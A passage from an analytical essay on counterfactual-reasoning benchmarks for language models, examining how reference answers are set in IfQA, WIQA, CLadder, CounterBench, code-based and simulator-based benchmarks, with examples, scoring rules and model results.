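Continuation doesn't help when a premise makes two things equal without specifying which one changes, as in the example of Bizet and Verdi. *Elmo's ABCs*, an educational video game, came out in North America in March 1999 and in Europe in April 2001. One *IfQA* question asks what year the game would have come out in Europe if it had come out in North America at the same time as in Europe. The answer is 1999 if the European date changes and 2001 if the North American date changes.

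Yu and colleagues have endorsed both answers. In May 2023, they treated 1999 as correct and used 2001 as an example of poor reasoning by a model. In the version they presented at a conference in December, with the same wording of the question, they gave 2001 as the reference answer and marked 1999 wrong. The grammar supports 2001, because the if-clause is about when the North American release happened. But on that reading the premise makes no difference, and the answer is the real date of the European release. A reader who assumes that the premise must matter will prefer 1999, and the same assumption supports "six hours" in the Los Angeles question.

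A different dispute concerns how far apart China's eastern and western extremes would be if the country, which all keeps Beijing time, adopted local time zones. All four systems that Yu and colleagues show answered five hours. The reference answer is four, because China spans about five geographical zones and the first and fifth are four hours apart. The researchers were right to reject "five", which is a counting error. But "four" depends on the government drawing the zones by geography. China had five official time zones before 1949, and the outermost two were only three hours apart because each was half an hour off the usual whole-hour zones. Someone who applied the continuation rule to the last time China had local zones would answer three.

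### Earlier benchmarks asked for directions, stories and choices

The answers in *IfQA* are names, dates or numbers. Three older benchmarks used other kinds of answer, and each kind was open to different disputes.

Tandon, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2019), in *WIQA*, asked only about the direction of an effect. Crowd workers read a short description of a process, such as the erosion of a beach, and filled in a chart of influences. Each link in the chart has a sign, plus if one change promotes the next and minus if it hinders it. A program turned paths through the chart into questions and multiplied the signs to get the answers. Here are two such paths:

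- Storms make the wind blow harder (+), which makes the waves bigger (+), which increases erosion (+). The product is plus, so "storms result in more erosion" gets the label "correct".
- A lack of wind works against bigger waves (−), and bigger waves increase erosion (+). The product is minus, so "no wind results in more erosion" gets the label "opposite".

The program created questions with a third label, "no effect", by taking a change from an unrelated text. For example, it asked whether more wildfires would result in more erosion by the ocean. It generated 40,695 questions from 2,107 charts.

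Asking only for the direction of an effect avoids arguments about its size, but multiplying the signs follows a single path. Rain waters a crop and can also wash away its fertilizer, and the signs alone don't show which effect is larger. Tandon and colleagues had five workers answer each test question and kept the 88% on which at least three agreed. Three people answered 100 of the remaining questions and averaged 96.3%, while the best model of the time scored 73.8% on the whole test set. The human score is somewhat inflated because the researchers had already removed the questions people disagreed about most.

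In *Counterfactual Story Reasoning and Generation*, Qin, Bosselut and colleagues (2019) used whole story endings as reference answers. Their benchmark, TimeTravel, starts from five-sentence stories. One worker replaced the second sentence with one contrary to it, and another edited the last three sentences as little as possible to make the story coherent again. This produced 29,849 rewritten endings.

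In one of the stories, Ana wants her baby girl to have pierced ears, takes her to a studio, puts diamond studs in the piercings and loves the earrings. The counterfactual version changes one sentence so that Ana doesn't like the idea of piercing. In the reference ending, she skips the studio, sticks tiny diamond stickers on the baby's ears and loves the fake earrings. A mother who disliked the idea could just as easily have done nothing. The worker added the stickers to preserve as much of the original text as possible, as the task required, but the smallest edit to the text doesn't necessarily describe the smallest change in the story's world.

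Qin and colleagues tried BLEU, which counts the short word sequences a model's ending shares with the reference ending. Across 800 endings, BLEU correlated at −0.18 with people's ratings of how well an ending respected the changed sentence. One early GPT model, trained on the rewritten endings, got a BLEU score of 80.1, against 65.1 for endings written by people. Yet people rated the model 1.46 out of 3 on respecting the change, the lowest of the 14 models, and rated the human endings 2.52. The researchers suspected that such models were copying or paraphrasing the original ending, which raises BLEU when the reference ending is itself mostly a copy. In *CoBe*, a newer benchmark for editing texts, Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues object that Qin and colleagues' benchmark relies on a single crowdsourced answer. Their own criteria accept several different edits.

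CRASS, which Frohberg and Binder released in 2022, uses multiple choice. According to *Causality for Large Language Models* (2024), each of its 274 items has a situation, a counterfactual question about it and three possible outcomes, one of them correct. Crowd workers validated the answers, which also provided a human baseline for comparison with models. In *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) print an example in which a woman opens a treasure chest, and the question is what would have happened if she hadn't. Only the answer that the chest would have remained closed is marked correct. The other choices are that it would have been open, "That is not possible" and "I don't know".

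The answer "closed" again relies on the continuation rule, and it isn't certain, because somebody else could have opened the chest. But a multiple-choice reference answer only has to be better than the other choices, and "closed" is clearly better than "open". How easily a critic can dispute a multiple-choice item therefore depends on its wrong answers. If the LeBron James question had offered the Cavaliers and three teams that had no interest in him, few people would have complained about the reference answer. If one of the choices had been "It can't be determined", many would have picked it.

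### Rewriting the LeBron James question

The obvious way to fix a disputed question is to state what its author meant. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) did this for ordinary factual questions. A language model classified between 15.9% and 53.4% of the questions in four well-known benchmarks as underspecified. These shares are rough, because the model matched expert-checked labels only 77% of the time. Other models then rewrote the questions, while the reference answers stayed the same. Scores rose in seven of the eight comparisons. For example, the F1 score of OpenAI's GPT-4o on the underspecified questions from HotpotQA rose from 34.6% to 51.8%.

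However, the rewriting models had access to the reference answers, and Huang and colleagues warn that some rewritten questions may have become too easy. A rewriter who has to produce a question with a given answer will look for a premise that implies that answer, even if the original premise implied a different one.

For the LeBron James question, a rewriter who has to arrive at the Cavaliers must move the premise back to June 29:

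> Suppose LeBron James had not opted out of his contract in June 2018, and the team that held the contract had kept him for all of the next season. Which team would he have played for in 2018–19? (Accept "Cleveland Cavaliers", "Cavaliers", "Cavs" or "Cleveland".)

This version removes every objection to the original. The premise is now false, so "the Lakers" is wrong. James isn't a free agent, and the second condition rules out a trade. Two people answering independently would almost certainly agree, and a program could grade the replies by exact match.

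But the rewritten question only requires a model to recall which team James had a contract with in June 2018 and accept the premise. The rewriter has already worked out what else would have to change for him to stay in Cleveland, so the question no longer tests whether the model would account for the fact that a free agent can sign with any team.

A rewriter who starts from the facts in the passage, and lets the answer change, would write something like this:

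> LeBron James became a free agent on June 29, 2018. Suppose that everything up to the end of June had happened as it did, but that the Lakers had then decided not to sign him. Which team would he have played for in 2018–19? If these facts don't settle it, answer "undetermined". (Accept only "undetermined".)

Exact match still works when the reference answer is "undetermined", and a correct answer requires recognizing that the earlier contract no longer ties James to Cleveland. But the writer has to offer "undetermined" on every question in the benchmark, including those with a definite answer, or its presence will reveal the answer. The writer also has to say how certain an outcome must be to count as settled. By the strictest standard, even the opening date of the Tokyo Olympics is undetermined, because an earthquake could have delayed the Games.

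| Version | What it holds fixed | Accepted answer | What a model has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing stated | Cavaliers | Guess that the worker wanted his previous team |
| Contract continues | His contract and his place in the team | Cavaliers | Recall which team held the contract |
| Free agent | Everything up to the end of June 2018 | Undetermined | See that he could have signed with any team |

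The free-agent version also has a drawback, because it gives no credit for good reasoning. Someone who knew the league well could make a good case that James would probably have gone back to Cleveland, but a model that made this case and answered "Cavaliers" would score zero, just like one that answered "the Lakers". To give credit for the argument, a grader would have to read it.

A benchmark could also ask both new versions and give a point only if both answers are right. A model that always names the previous team would answer "Cavaliers" to both and fail. To pass, a model would have to change its answer when different facts are held fixed, which the original question never required.

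## Can a formal causal model supply the reference answer?

The rewritten LeBron James questions specify what to hold fixed only for the few facts their writer thought to mention, while a structural causal model specifies this for every variable it contains. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the theory of these models, and several benchmarks now use them to calculate reference answers instead of asking crowd workers.

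Chen, Singh and colleagues give the standard definition in *CounterBench*. A structural causal model consists of a set of variables, background factors from outside the model, and one equation for each variable. Each equation has the form V = f(Pa(V), U), where Pa(V) is the set of the variable's direct causes, or "parents", and U is the background factors that also affect it. The causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. It shows only what causes what, while the equations also specify how large each effect is and how several causes combine.

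### Abduction, action and prediction

Suppose that a pupil's score on a short test, Y, depends on her hours of tutoring, X, and on everything else about her, U:

Y = 2X + U

She had 3 hours of tutoring and scored 7. What would she have scored with 5 hours? Pearl's method takes three steps:

1. **Abduction:** infer the background factors from what actually happened. Since 7 = 2 × 3 + U, U is 1.
2. **Action:** set X to 5, ignoring whatever normally determines how much tutoring she gets. All the other equations stay as they were.
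3. **Prediction:** calculate the result with the inferred background factors. Y = 2 × 5 + 1 = 11.

An example of an intervention question is "What would pupils score on average if a school gave them all 5 hours of tutoring?" It involves no particular pupil or past result, so the first step, inferring U, is unnecessary. If U averages zero across pupils, the answer is 10. The counterfactual answer is one point higher because this pupil's actual score showed that she does one point better than the average pupil with the same amount of tutoring.

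Pearl arranges causal questions on a ladder with three rungs. The lowest is for questions about association, such as what pupils who happen to have 5 hours of tutoring score on average. That average could be well above 10 if the keenest pupils sign up for the most tutoring. Intervention questions are on the second rung and counterfactual questions on the third.

The second step rules out backtracking because setting a variable from outside leaves its causes unchanged. In Lewis's example, Jim asks Jack for help even though they quarrelled, and Jack refuses. The method keeps the background factors and every equation except the one it replaces, then recalculates everything downstream of the change.

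A formal causal model gives definite answers only because somebody has already chosen its equations. If the model makes a city's time zone depend on its longitude, moving Los Angeles to the east coast puts it six hours behind Paris, but if the time zone is a background factor that the government chooses freely, Los Angeles stays nine hours behind. The action step also needs a definite value for each variable it changes. In Ciardelli and colleagues' experiment with hallway switches, "if A was down" supplies that value, but "if A and B were not both up" doesn't. "If Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots" has the same problem. In its basic form, the method can't answer either question until somebody specifies which variable changes.

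### Two causal models that no experiment can tell apart

It might seem that enough data would settle which equations are right. For counterfactual questions, even a perfect experiment may not be enough.

Let X be 1 if a patient takes a drug and 0 if not, and let Y be 1 if the patient recovers and 0 if not. U is 1 or 0 with equal chance. In the first causal model, Y = U, so half of all patients recover with or without the drug. In the second, Y = X XOR U, so Y is 1 when exactly one of X and U is 1. Here the drug cures patients whose U is 0 and prevents recovery in those whose U is 1.

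| | Y = U | Y = X XOR U |
|---|---|---|
| Share who recover when nobody takes the drug | 50% | 50% |
| Share who recover when everybody takes it | 50% | 50% |
| U, for a patient who took the drug and recovered | 1 | 0 |
| Would that patient have recovered without it? | Yes | No |

A randomized trial of any size would give the same result under both causal models, because each patient either takes the drug or doesn't, and nobody sees the other outcome. But the models imply opposite answers about every patient who took the drug. If a benchmark described only the trial and then asked about one of these patients, neither "yes" nor "no" would be a defensible reference answer.

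Trial results can sometimes narrow the answer to a range. The probability of necessity is the chance that someone who took the drug and recovered would not have recovered without it. Suppose 80 of every 100 patients recover with the drug and 30 without it. At most 30 patients would recover either way, since only 30 recover without the drug. At least 10 would, because 80 and 30 add up to 10 more than 100. So of the 80 who recover with the drug, between 50 and 70 would not have recovered without it, which puts the probability of necessity between 62.5% and 87.5%.

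In general, if p₁ is the recovery rate with the drug and p₀ the rate without it, the probability lies between (p₁ − p₀) / p₁ and (1 − p₀) / p₁, cut off at 0 and 1. In the coin example both rates are 0.5, so the bounds are 0 and 1 and the trial doesn't narrow the range at all. With rates of 80% and 30%, "she probably needed it" is correct under any causal model that fits the trial. Getting a single percentage requires a further assumption. For example, if the drug never stops anyone from recovering, the 30 in 100 people who would recover without it would also recover with it, and the probability is 62.5%.

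### CLadder's calculated answers

A benchmark maker can avoid the problem by inventing the causal model and describing it in the question. CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023, is one of the most widely used benchmarks of this kind. Its test set has 10,112 questions, 3,792 of them counterfactual. According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), each example has four parts: a causal graph of yes-or-no variables, a query, a program that computes the answer from the graph and query, and a template that turns them into English.

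In one counterfactual question, blowing out a candle and the candle having wax cause a room to be dark. The candle has wax, and the question is whether the room would be dark if the man in it had not blown out the candle. The causal model's equation makes the room dark only when both causes are present, so the answer is no.

CLadder also has versions that separate reasoning from general knowledge. In a reversed version of the candle question, having a brother replaces blowing out the candle. The answer is still no, although experience suggests that a brother makes no difference to the light. Other versions replace the nouns with nonsense words.

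Even the sensible version has an odd equation. A candle without wax gives no light, so the room would be dark whether or not anybody blew on the candle, but under the equation it would be light. This doesn't affect the answer, because the candle in the question has wax. The question also asks the reader to imagine a self-contained world "without any unmentioned factors or causal relationships", so the reader should not correct the equation.

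CLadder's counterfactual questions avoid the coin problem in two ways. Some, like the candle question, have equations that don't involve chance. Others concern averages that the graph and the stated probabilities determine, such as the part of a treatment's effect that passes through an intermediate variable. None concerns what would have happened to one patient whose background factors are unspecified.

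The early scores are now mainly of historical interest. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) used CLadder's program to generate 9,866 new questions. GPT-4, from 2023, answered 71.0% of them correctly, and GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, answered 94.7% correctly when allowed to reason first.

Clarke and colleagues also found that many reference answers are easy to predict without causal reasoning. One type of question asks whether one of two independent causes of the same effect affects the other. The correct answer is always no, or yes if the question asks whether it does *not* affect the other. The program includes a correlation in the question but never uses it to compute the answer. For another type, comparing the first two percentages and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease" is nearly always enough to predict the answer.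 These reference answers are correct, but matching them doesn't show whether a system reasoned about causes or noticed the pattern.

To measure how well such patterns predict the answers, the researchers trained a random forest, a simple statistical classifier, on features such as the question's length, its first few numbers and whether it contained words like "not". It scored 87% overall. Language models also scored 11 to 21 percentage points above chance after the researchers deleted numbers needed for the calculation. Clarke and colleagues conclude that recent language models have most likely learned patterns from the many copies of CLadder online.

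That explanation is weaker for questions like the one about the candle. The random forest scored 48.6% on those, no better than guessing, while GPT-5.5 scored 94.0%. If GPT-5.5 is using a shortcut there, the random forest didn't learn it.

### Does CounterBench's wording fix its answers?

In *CounterBench*, Chen and colleagues replaced everyday stories with made-up words such as "Ziklo" and "Blaf". The benchmark has 1,200 yes-or-no questions, each involving five to nine events, and exactly half the answers are yes. The equations are deterministic, so a program can calculate every answer. But the person or language model answering sees only sentences and has to translate them back into equations.

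The simplest type is a chain in which X causes V1, V1 causes V2, and so on through V5, which causes Y. The question is whether Y would occur if X did not. The reference answer is no, but "X causes V1" doesn't imply that V1 wouldn't happen without X. Rain causes wet streets, for example, but a burst pipe can also make them wet. To reach "no", a reader has to assume that V1 has no other cause and that it doesn't happen without a cause. The full questions open with the same sentence about unmentioned factors as CLadder's questions. That sentence supplies the first assumption, and nearly all readers will make the second themselves.

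The second assumption doesn't always match the equations. In an example that Chen and colleagues used to show language models how to solve these questions, Ziklo causes *not* Blaf, and the question removes Ziklo. The story gives no cause for Blaf, so a reader who assumes that nothing happens without a cause would conclude that Blaf doesn't occur. In the worked solution, Blaf does occur, because Chen and colleagues treat the sentence as the equation Blaf = NOT Ziklo, which fixes Blaf's value whether or not Ziklo occurs. The final answer is no on either reading.

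The phrase "together cause" is a more serious problem. If rain and melting snow together caused a flood, neither may have been enough alone, or both may have contributed when either would have been enough. CounterBench's equations require both causes. In one of its question templates, X and V1 together cause V2, which leads through a chain to Y. The question asks whether Y would occur without X, given that V1 has occurred. The answer is no if V2 needs both causes, but yes if either is enough, because V1 still produces V2.

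Many other questions have the same answer on both readings. One asks whether Wrox would occur without Nuv and Splee. In its causal model, Nuv causes Splee, Blen and Druk. The absence of Druk causes Plog, Plog causes Skrim, and either Skrim or Druk causes Zimb, which leads through Yurd to Wrox. If Druk doesn't occur, Zimb occurs through Plog and Skrim. If Druk does occur for some unlisted reason, it causes Zimb directly. Wrox follows either way, so nobody could reasonably dispute the answer "yes".

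The table compares four of the published questions and templates. In the fourth, which is about Klep, Wrenk causes Yobb, the absence of Yobb causes Glim, and Glim causes Klep. The question removes Wrenk and an earlier event in the chain, Praf.

| Question | Answer from the equations | If either of two "together" causes is enough | If events can have unlisted causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would Y occur without X, at the start of a simple chain? | No | No | Open |
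| Would Y occur without X, if X and V1 "together" cause V2 and V1 has occurred? | No | Yes | Open |
| Would Wrox occur without Nuv and Splee? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Would Klep occur without Praf and Wrenk? | Yes | Yes | Open |

The opening sentence rules out the last column, so only the second question is open to serious dispute. Its reference answer still follows from the more natural reading of "together", and a reader who sees many CounterBench questions could infer the convention because others use "or". A language model that sees one question at a time may not have that clue. Replacing "together cause" with "cause, but only if both occur" would remove the ambiguity.

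Chen and colleagues had two doctoral students trained in causal inference agree on standards and then answer 200 of the questions. The students averaged 97.75%. This suggests that people who know the conventions reach the reference answers, but it doesn't show that ordinary readers would. Testing that would require giving the questions to people who had not discussed how to read them, as Ciardelli and colleagues did in their light-switch study.

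The conventions may also have affected the scores. Without special instructions, GPT-4o scored 52.8%, about what guessing would produce. It reached 75.8% with a prompt that led it through the causal graph step by step, and 89.4% with CoIn, Chen and colleagues' own prompting method. The CoIn prompt includes instructions to work through the events systematically and check the result, along with solved examples and a statement that relations can take the form of AND, OR or NOT. Some of CoIn's 14-point gain over the step-by-step prompt may therefore come from telling GPT-4o how to read the sentences.

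But ambiguity can't explain every wrong answer. In one published answer to the Wrox question, a language model concluded that without Druk there would be no Plog. That is wrong under any convention, because the question says that the *absence* of Druk causes Plog. Much newer systems have done no better. Clarke and colleagues found that OpenAI's 2026 models still scored near 50% on CounterBench, whether or not they could reason before giving a one-word answer.

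### Hiding a variable in a computer program

Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, make a different objection to questions like CounterBench's. These questions state all the causal relations and have no hidden background factors, so a solver has nothing to infer from what actually happened. It can change the input and work forwards, which is only an intervention. The pupil example would have the same problem if the question stated at the start that U is 1.

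The researchers' alternative, published in October 2025, uses short computer programs with a hidden variable. One program takes a number x and draws a hidden whole number r between 2 and 8. If x is greater than 15, it returns x + r when r is less than 5, and r × x otherwise. If x is 15 or less, it returns r − x.

Suppose the program ran with x = 10 and returned −5. What would it have returned in the same run if x had been 20? Abduction gives r = 5, because 5 − 10 = −5. With x set to 20 and r kept at 5, the program takes the r × x branch and returns 100. The intervention version of the question includes the value of r, so only the last calculation remains.

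Code avoids the trouble with "causes" and "together", since every condition has an exact meaning and running the program produces the reference answer. But there may still be more than one answer, because several hidden values may fit what happened. For example, a simpler program multiplies x by a hidden number r between 1 and 6 and returns the remainder after dividing by 6. With x = 2 it returned 2, so r could be 1 or 4. If x had been 3, the program would have returned 3 for r = 1 and 0 for r = 4.

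Vashishtha and colleagues count both answers as valid and compare the language model's list with the complete set. Exact match gives credit only for the whole set, so a reply of "3" would score 0 on exact match and 0.67 on F1. This is close to Lewis's treatment of Bizet and Verdi, where the right answer is "French or Italian" rather than either nationality alone. Here, however, a program can list all the possibilities, so the benchmark's makers don't have to think of them.

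The exact-match scores of three language models on the counterfactual questions varied widely with the type of program:

| Type of program | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple if-statements | 25.6% | 60.6% | 76.2% |
| Longer, more deeply nested if-statements | 32.9% | 59.0% | 90.2% |
| Three hidden variables | 41.7% | 58.8% | 42.3% |
| While-loops | 4.4% | 46.9% | 74.4% |

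All three have since been overtaken, but the comparison with the intervention versions, which supply the hidden values, is still informative. Reasoning models such as o4-mini were nearly perfect on those versions of the same programs. Most models without extended reasoning scored below 10% on the counterfactual questions with while-loops, and many of those scored over 70% when given the hidden values. Vashishtha and colleagues put the overall drop for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 at 25–40%, but o4-mini's drop must have been smaller on the nested if-statements, where it still scored 90.2%.

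They attribute the drop mainly to failures of abduction, but their scoring rule probably adds to it. An intervention question has one answer because it reveals the hidden value. A counterfactual question may have several, and a model that finds all but one gets no credit under exact match. On the simple programs, GPT-4o's F1 score was 50.6%, about twice its exact-match score, so it must often have found some of the answers. A fairer comparison would include only questions for which a single hidden value fits.

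The researchers also turned the idea into word problems, with a hidden cost in an everyday setting such as an office party. Suppose 20 trays of food at $10 each came to $230 because of an extra charge. At the same price, 25 trays would have cost $280 if the charge was a flat $30, but $287.50 if it was $1.50 a tray. The bill fits both equations, just as the drug trial fitted both causal models, so the question has to specify which kind of charge it was.

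### Recognizing a correct answer in another form

A yes, a no or a number is easy to compare with a reference answer. Some causal benchmarks ask for a formula, and two formulas can look different but mean the same thing. For example, P(Y | do(X)) is the probability of Y when somebody sets X from outside, and P(Y | X) is the probability of Y among cases where X happens to occur. The two are equal in a randomized drug trial, because the researchers pick at random which patients take the drug, but an exact-match program would still treat them as different answers.

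He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification*, built a checker that looks for a proof that two formulas are equivalent. Besides ordinary probability theory, it uses three rules that Pearl published in 1995, each of which applies only if the causal graph meets certain conditions:

- Add or remove an observation that carries no further information about the outcome.
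- Replace setting a variable with observing it, or the reverse, when the two would give the same result.
- Add or remove an action that has no effect on the outcome.

The checker applies every permitted rule to the language model's formula, then every permitted rule to each result, until it reaches the reference formula or a limit on the number of steps. He and colleagues used the checker, exact match, and GPT-4o as a judge to grade four small language models' formulas for CLadder questions. The table gives the share of formulas each method counted as correct.

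| Language model | Exact match | GPT-4o as judge | Proof checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 60% | 73% |
| Mistral 7B | 58% | 80% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 88% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemma 7B | 80% | 58% | 84% |

Exact match missed more than a third of the Mistral answers that the checker proved correct. Most of the recovered answers came from the second rule, because CLadder writes its reference formulas in terms of observations and the language models often wrote "do". The judge did worse than exact match on the last two rows. In each of those rows, at least 22% of all the formulas must have been ones that the judge rejected even though they differed from the reference only in formatting.

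Each proof depends on a causal graph, and in this test the language models supplied the graphs along with their formulas. If a graph leaves out a common cause of the drug and the recovery, the second rule can seem to apply when it doesn't, and a wrong formula may pass. The checker also handles only the two lower rungs of Pearl's ladder. Its formulas can express the recovery rate if everybody took the drug, but not whether a patient who took it and recovered would have recovered without it.

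Other questions have several correct answers that aren't equivalent. Suppose that family income affects both a pupil's score and her parents' interest in school, and that this interest determines how much tutoring she gets. To estimate the effect of tutoring from school records, a researcher could adjust for income, for parents' interest or for both. CLEAR, another causal benchmark, includes questions that any valid set of this kind would answer, but it lists only one set as the answer to each. Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues (2026), in *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails*, used a program to test several replies to each question against the causal graph and pick one. In a subset of questions that they audited, 11 of the 21 valid answers the program picked differed from the listed one, so exact match would have marked those 11 wrong.

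## Can the alternative course of events be run and observed?

A benchmark maker who doesn't want to rely on anyone's reasoning could try to make the premise true and watch what happens. This is impossible with real history, which happens only once. The psychologist Philip Tetlock gives a Cold War example in *Philip Tetlock on why accurate forecasting matters*, a 2019 80,000 Hours interview. Some people believe the Soviet Union would have pushed further if it had seen weakness in the United States. Others believe it was collapsing economically, that events would have gone much the same way, and that President Reagan wasted hundreds of billions of dollars on defence. Both views fit everything that happened, so people can hold them indefinitely.

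Researchers can, however, run a computer simulation as often as they like. They can save it, change something, let it continue, and compare the result with what happened without the change.

### IARPA's experiments with simulated history

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, tried this in FOCUS, a programme it proposed in 2017. An analyst who reviews an intelligence failure may conclude that double-checking an assumption would have prevented it. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* notes that there had been little research on how accurate such counterfactual claims are.

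Hundreds of people predicted outcomes in complex simulations, including the strategy game Civilization V and a simulated pandemic, according to Quartz's *How individuals and companies can get better at making decisions*. The researchers had run the pandemic simulation many times, with schools closed in some runs and open in others, so they could calculate how much difference closing schools made.

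*A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* (Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, 2021) describes an IARPA-funded competition of this kind. Participants learned one of five simulations, including the board game Stratego and the card game Hanabi, and worked in teams of three for 12 hours over six days. Each team answered 18 questions, six for each of three changes to the simulated events. Participants studied what had actually happened, listed at least five causes of the outcome in question, and made a forecast. They then discussed their disagreements and revised the forecast.

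The researchers compared ways of combining the three members' forecasts. The best was to include everyone's early forecasts as well as their final ones, which lowered the team's error score by 0.0066 compared with an unweighted combination. Giving more weight to members who had been more accurate about the factual outcomes raised the error by 0.0019. These differences don't measure how good people were at counterfactual forecasting. IARPA's summary of the finished programme claims that the programme helped analysts answer such questions correctly, but gives no figures.

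### Editing a saved game

In June 2026, Lee and colleagues published a first version of ForecastBench-Sim that applied the idea to language models. They used Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on the Civilization series, in which several civilizations found cities, develop technologies and fight wars. A question about an edited game works like this:

1. The computer plays all the civilizations up to turn 60, and the researchers save the game.
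2. A program turns the saved game into a written report on each civilization's cities, money, technologies and history.
3. The researchers copy the saved game and change one thing in the copy.
4. A language model reads the report and a description of the change, then gives the probability of some later event. For example, it might have to say how likely a civilization with 19 cities is to have more than 25 by turn 240.
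5. The computer plays on from the edited copy, and the researchers score the forecast against what happens there.

The score is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

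Lee's team tried two edits, changing a civilization's government to a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury. They asked nine models for forecasts with and without a description of the edit, and scored both sets against the edited game. The description improved every model's score, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and by 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

The researchers also checked whether models were reacting merely to the word "if". Claude Opus 4.5, which was not one of the nine models, had a Brier score of 0.169 on the ordinary questions. It scored 0.165 with a placebo if-clause that changed nothing, and 0.360 when the if-clause changed the government to a republic. The researchers conclude that the model responded to the content of the edit, and the placebo result supports this. But 0.360 is much worse than the score from always answering 50%, so the test provides no evidence that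 Opus 4.5 understood the effects of a change of government. It may have reasoned badly about republics, or the edited game may have been hard to predict.

### A thousand continuations instead of one

When a forecast is scored against only one continuation, the score depends heavily on luck. Suppose a civilization has a 30% chance of losing its capital after the edit. One forecaster says 30% and another says 0%. In seven continuations out of ten, the capital survives and the second forecaster gets the better score (0 against 0.09, where lower is better), despite being wrong about the risk.

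For the November 2026 version, Lee and colleagues therefore continued each saved world 1,000 times with different random numbers. If the capital falls in 300 runs, the reference answer is 30%, and a forecast's score is its squared distance from that answer. The first forecaster scores 0 and the second 0.09. The benchmark rewards giving the right probability for an event even when another outcome is more likely, as Hájek's view of counterfactuals would require.

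The researchers tested 24 models on three simulators, with the models' reasoning set as low as each allowed.

| Simulator | Simulated worlds | What models had to forecast | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropolis, based on SimCity | 15 cities | Disasters and other changes in a city, many of them rare | Every model overestimated rare events, with average forecasts of 5% to 30% for events that had an average probability of 1.5% |
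| Freeciv | 8 games | The later game, before and after learning one fact about turns 61 to 90 | Models usually adjusted in the right direction, but by the wrong amount, and were no more accurate on average |
| Starsim, a disease simulator | 4 epidemics | New infections, with and without vaccination | All 23 models with complete answers beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine |

Of these, only the Starsim questions involve an edit. In Freeciv, a model may be told that a civilization lost three cities, and the reference answer comes from the replays in which that happened without intervention. In many of those replays a neighbour had probably become strong, so the answer reflects the neighbour's strength as well as the loss. Deleting three cities from the saved game would not have made the neighbour any stronger. The Freeciv questions are therefore about association, the lowest rung of Pearl's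 ladder of causation, while the Starsim vaccination questions are about intervention.

In one of the epidemics, 1,129 of the 5,000 people had caught the disease by day 20. With a quarter of the population vaccinated on day 21, about 1,800 more caught it by day 40. With half vaccinated, about 960 more did, and with 90% vaccinated, about 160. Models with higher scores on a general index of capability tended to forecast such numbers better (a rank correlation of 0.67). But on the questions without a vaccine, only 7 of the 24 models beat a forecast calculated from standard epidemic equations using only information in the report.

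The vaccination score also mixes the ability to forecast the epidemic with the ability to estimate the vaccine's effect. Suppose an epidemic would infect 2,000 people without the vaccine and 1,000 with it, and a model forecasts 3,000 and 2,000. The model correctly estimates that the vaccine prevents 1,000 infections, but it scores badly because its forecast for the vaccinated population is 1,000 too high.

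Even with a simulator, the researchers had to decide what to hold fixed. They first took the reference answers from separate epidemics in which the number of people infected by day 20 was within 15% of the number in the report. Two such epidemics can differ in how many people are still infectious, and therefore in what happens next. They later replaced these answers with ones from 1,000 continuations of the exact epidemic in the report and rescored the forecasts they had already collected.

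The new answers are better defined, but they depend on details that the models never see, such as who is infected and whom they meet. A forecaster with only the report may not be able to match the answers exactly. The forecast from the epidemic equations also lacked those details, so their absence can't explain why it beat some models.

### Measuring the effect of an edit

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CIVWORLDBENCH*, a benchmark from October 2026, score the predicted effect separately. They also use Freeciv, with 475 simulated worlds and 1,900 points at which a model has to make predictions. From each suitable saved game, they run four branches:

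- a control with no edit;
- a repeat of the control, to check that the saved game replays correctly;
- a branch with a real edit, such as destroying large cities or making a civilization much more aggressive;
- a branch with a placebo edit, such as destroying small cities or raising aggression by 3 points instead of 90.

The actual effect is the difference between the edited branch and the control. The predicted effect is the difference between the model's own forecasts for the two. A measure called capture compares them:

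capture = 1 − (sum of the errors in the predicted effects) / (sum of the sizes of the actual effects)

If an edit gives a civilization 10 more military units and the model predicts 15 more, capture is 1 − 5/10 = 0.5. A prediction of 25 more gives −0.5, and a prediction of no effect gives 0. A negative score therefore means the model would have scored higher by predicting no effect.

All eleven models had negative scores in the main setting, where they could see reports on every civilization. Yet ten of them predicted the direction of the effect correctly more than half the time. The table shows three of the models and an "expert", which is GPT-5.6 Sol with a game manual and calculation tools. Forecasting skill is the score on questions without an edit, where 0 means no better than continuing the recent trend and 1 is perfect. Selectivity is near 1 if a model changes its forecasts much more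 for real edits than for placebos, and near 0 if it changes them equally.

| | Forecasting skill | Direction of effect correct | Capture | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.37 | 57% | −0.25 | −0.05 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.27 | 63% | −0.60 | −0.02 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.33 | 65% | −0.08 | 0.12 |
| Expert (GPT-5.6 Sol with manual and tools) | 0.37 | 76% | 0.13 | 0.86 |

GLM-5.3 was the best of the eleven models at ordinary forecasting but below average at predicting the direction of an effect. A benchmark with only ordinary forecasting questions would therefore be a poor guide to which model best predicts the effect of an edit.

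Li and colleagues attribute the negative capture scores to overreaction. Depending on the model, 17% to 35% of the predictions that got the direction right were more than twice the size of the actual effect. Most models also changed their forecasts about as much for a placebo as for a real edit. A model that reads about a lost city seems to predict as if the loss must matter, much as a reader of the Los Angeles question assumes that moving the city must change the answer. The expert largely avoided this mistake, so the reports contained enough information to do better.

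### Same dice or fresh dice?

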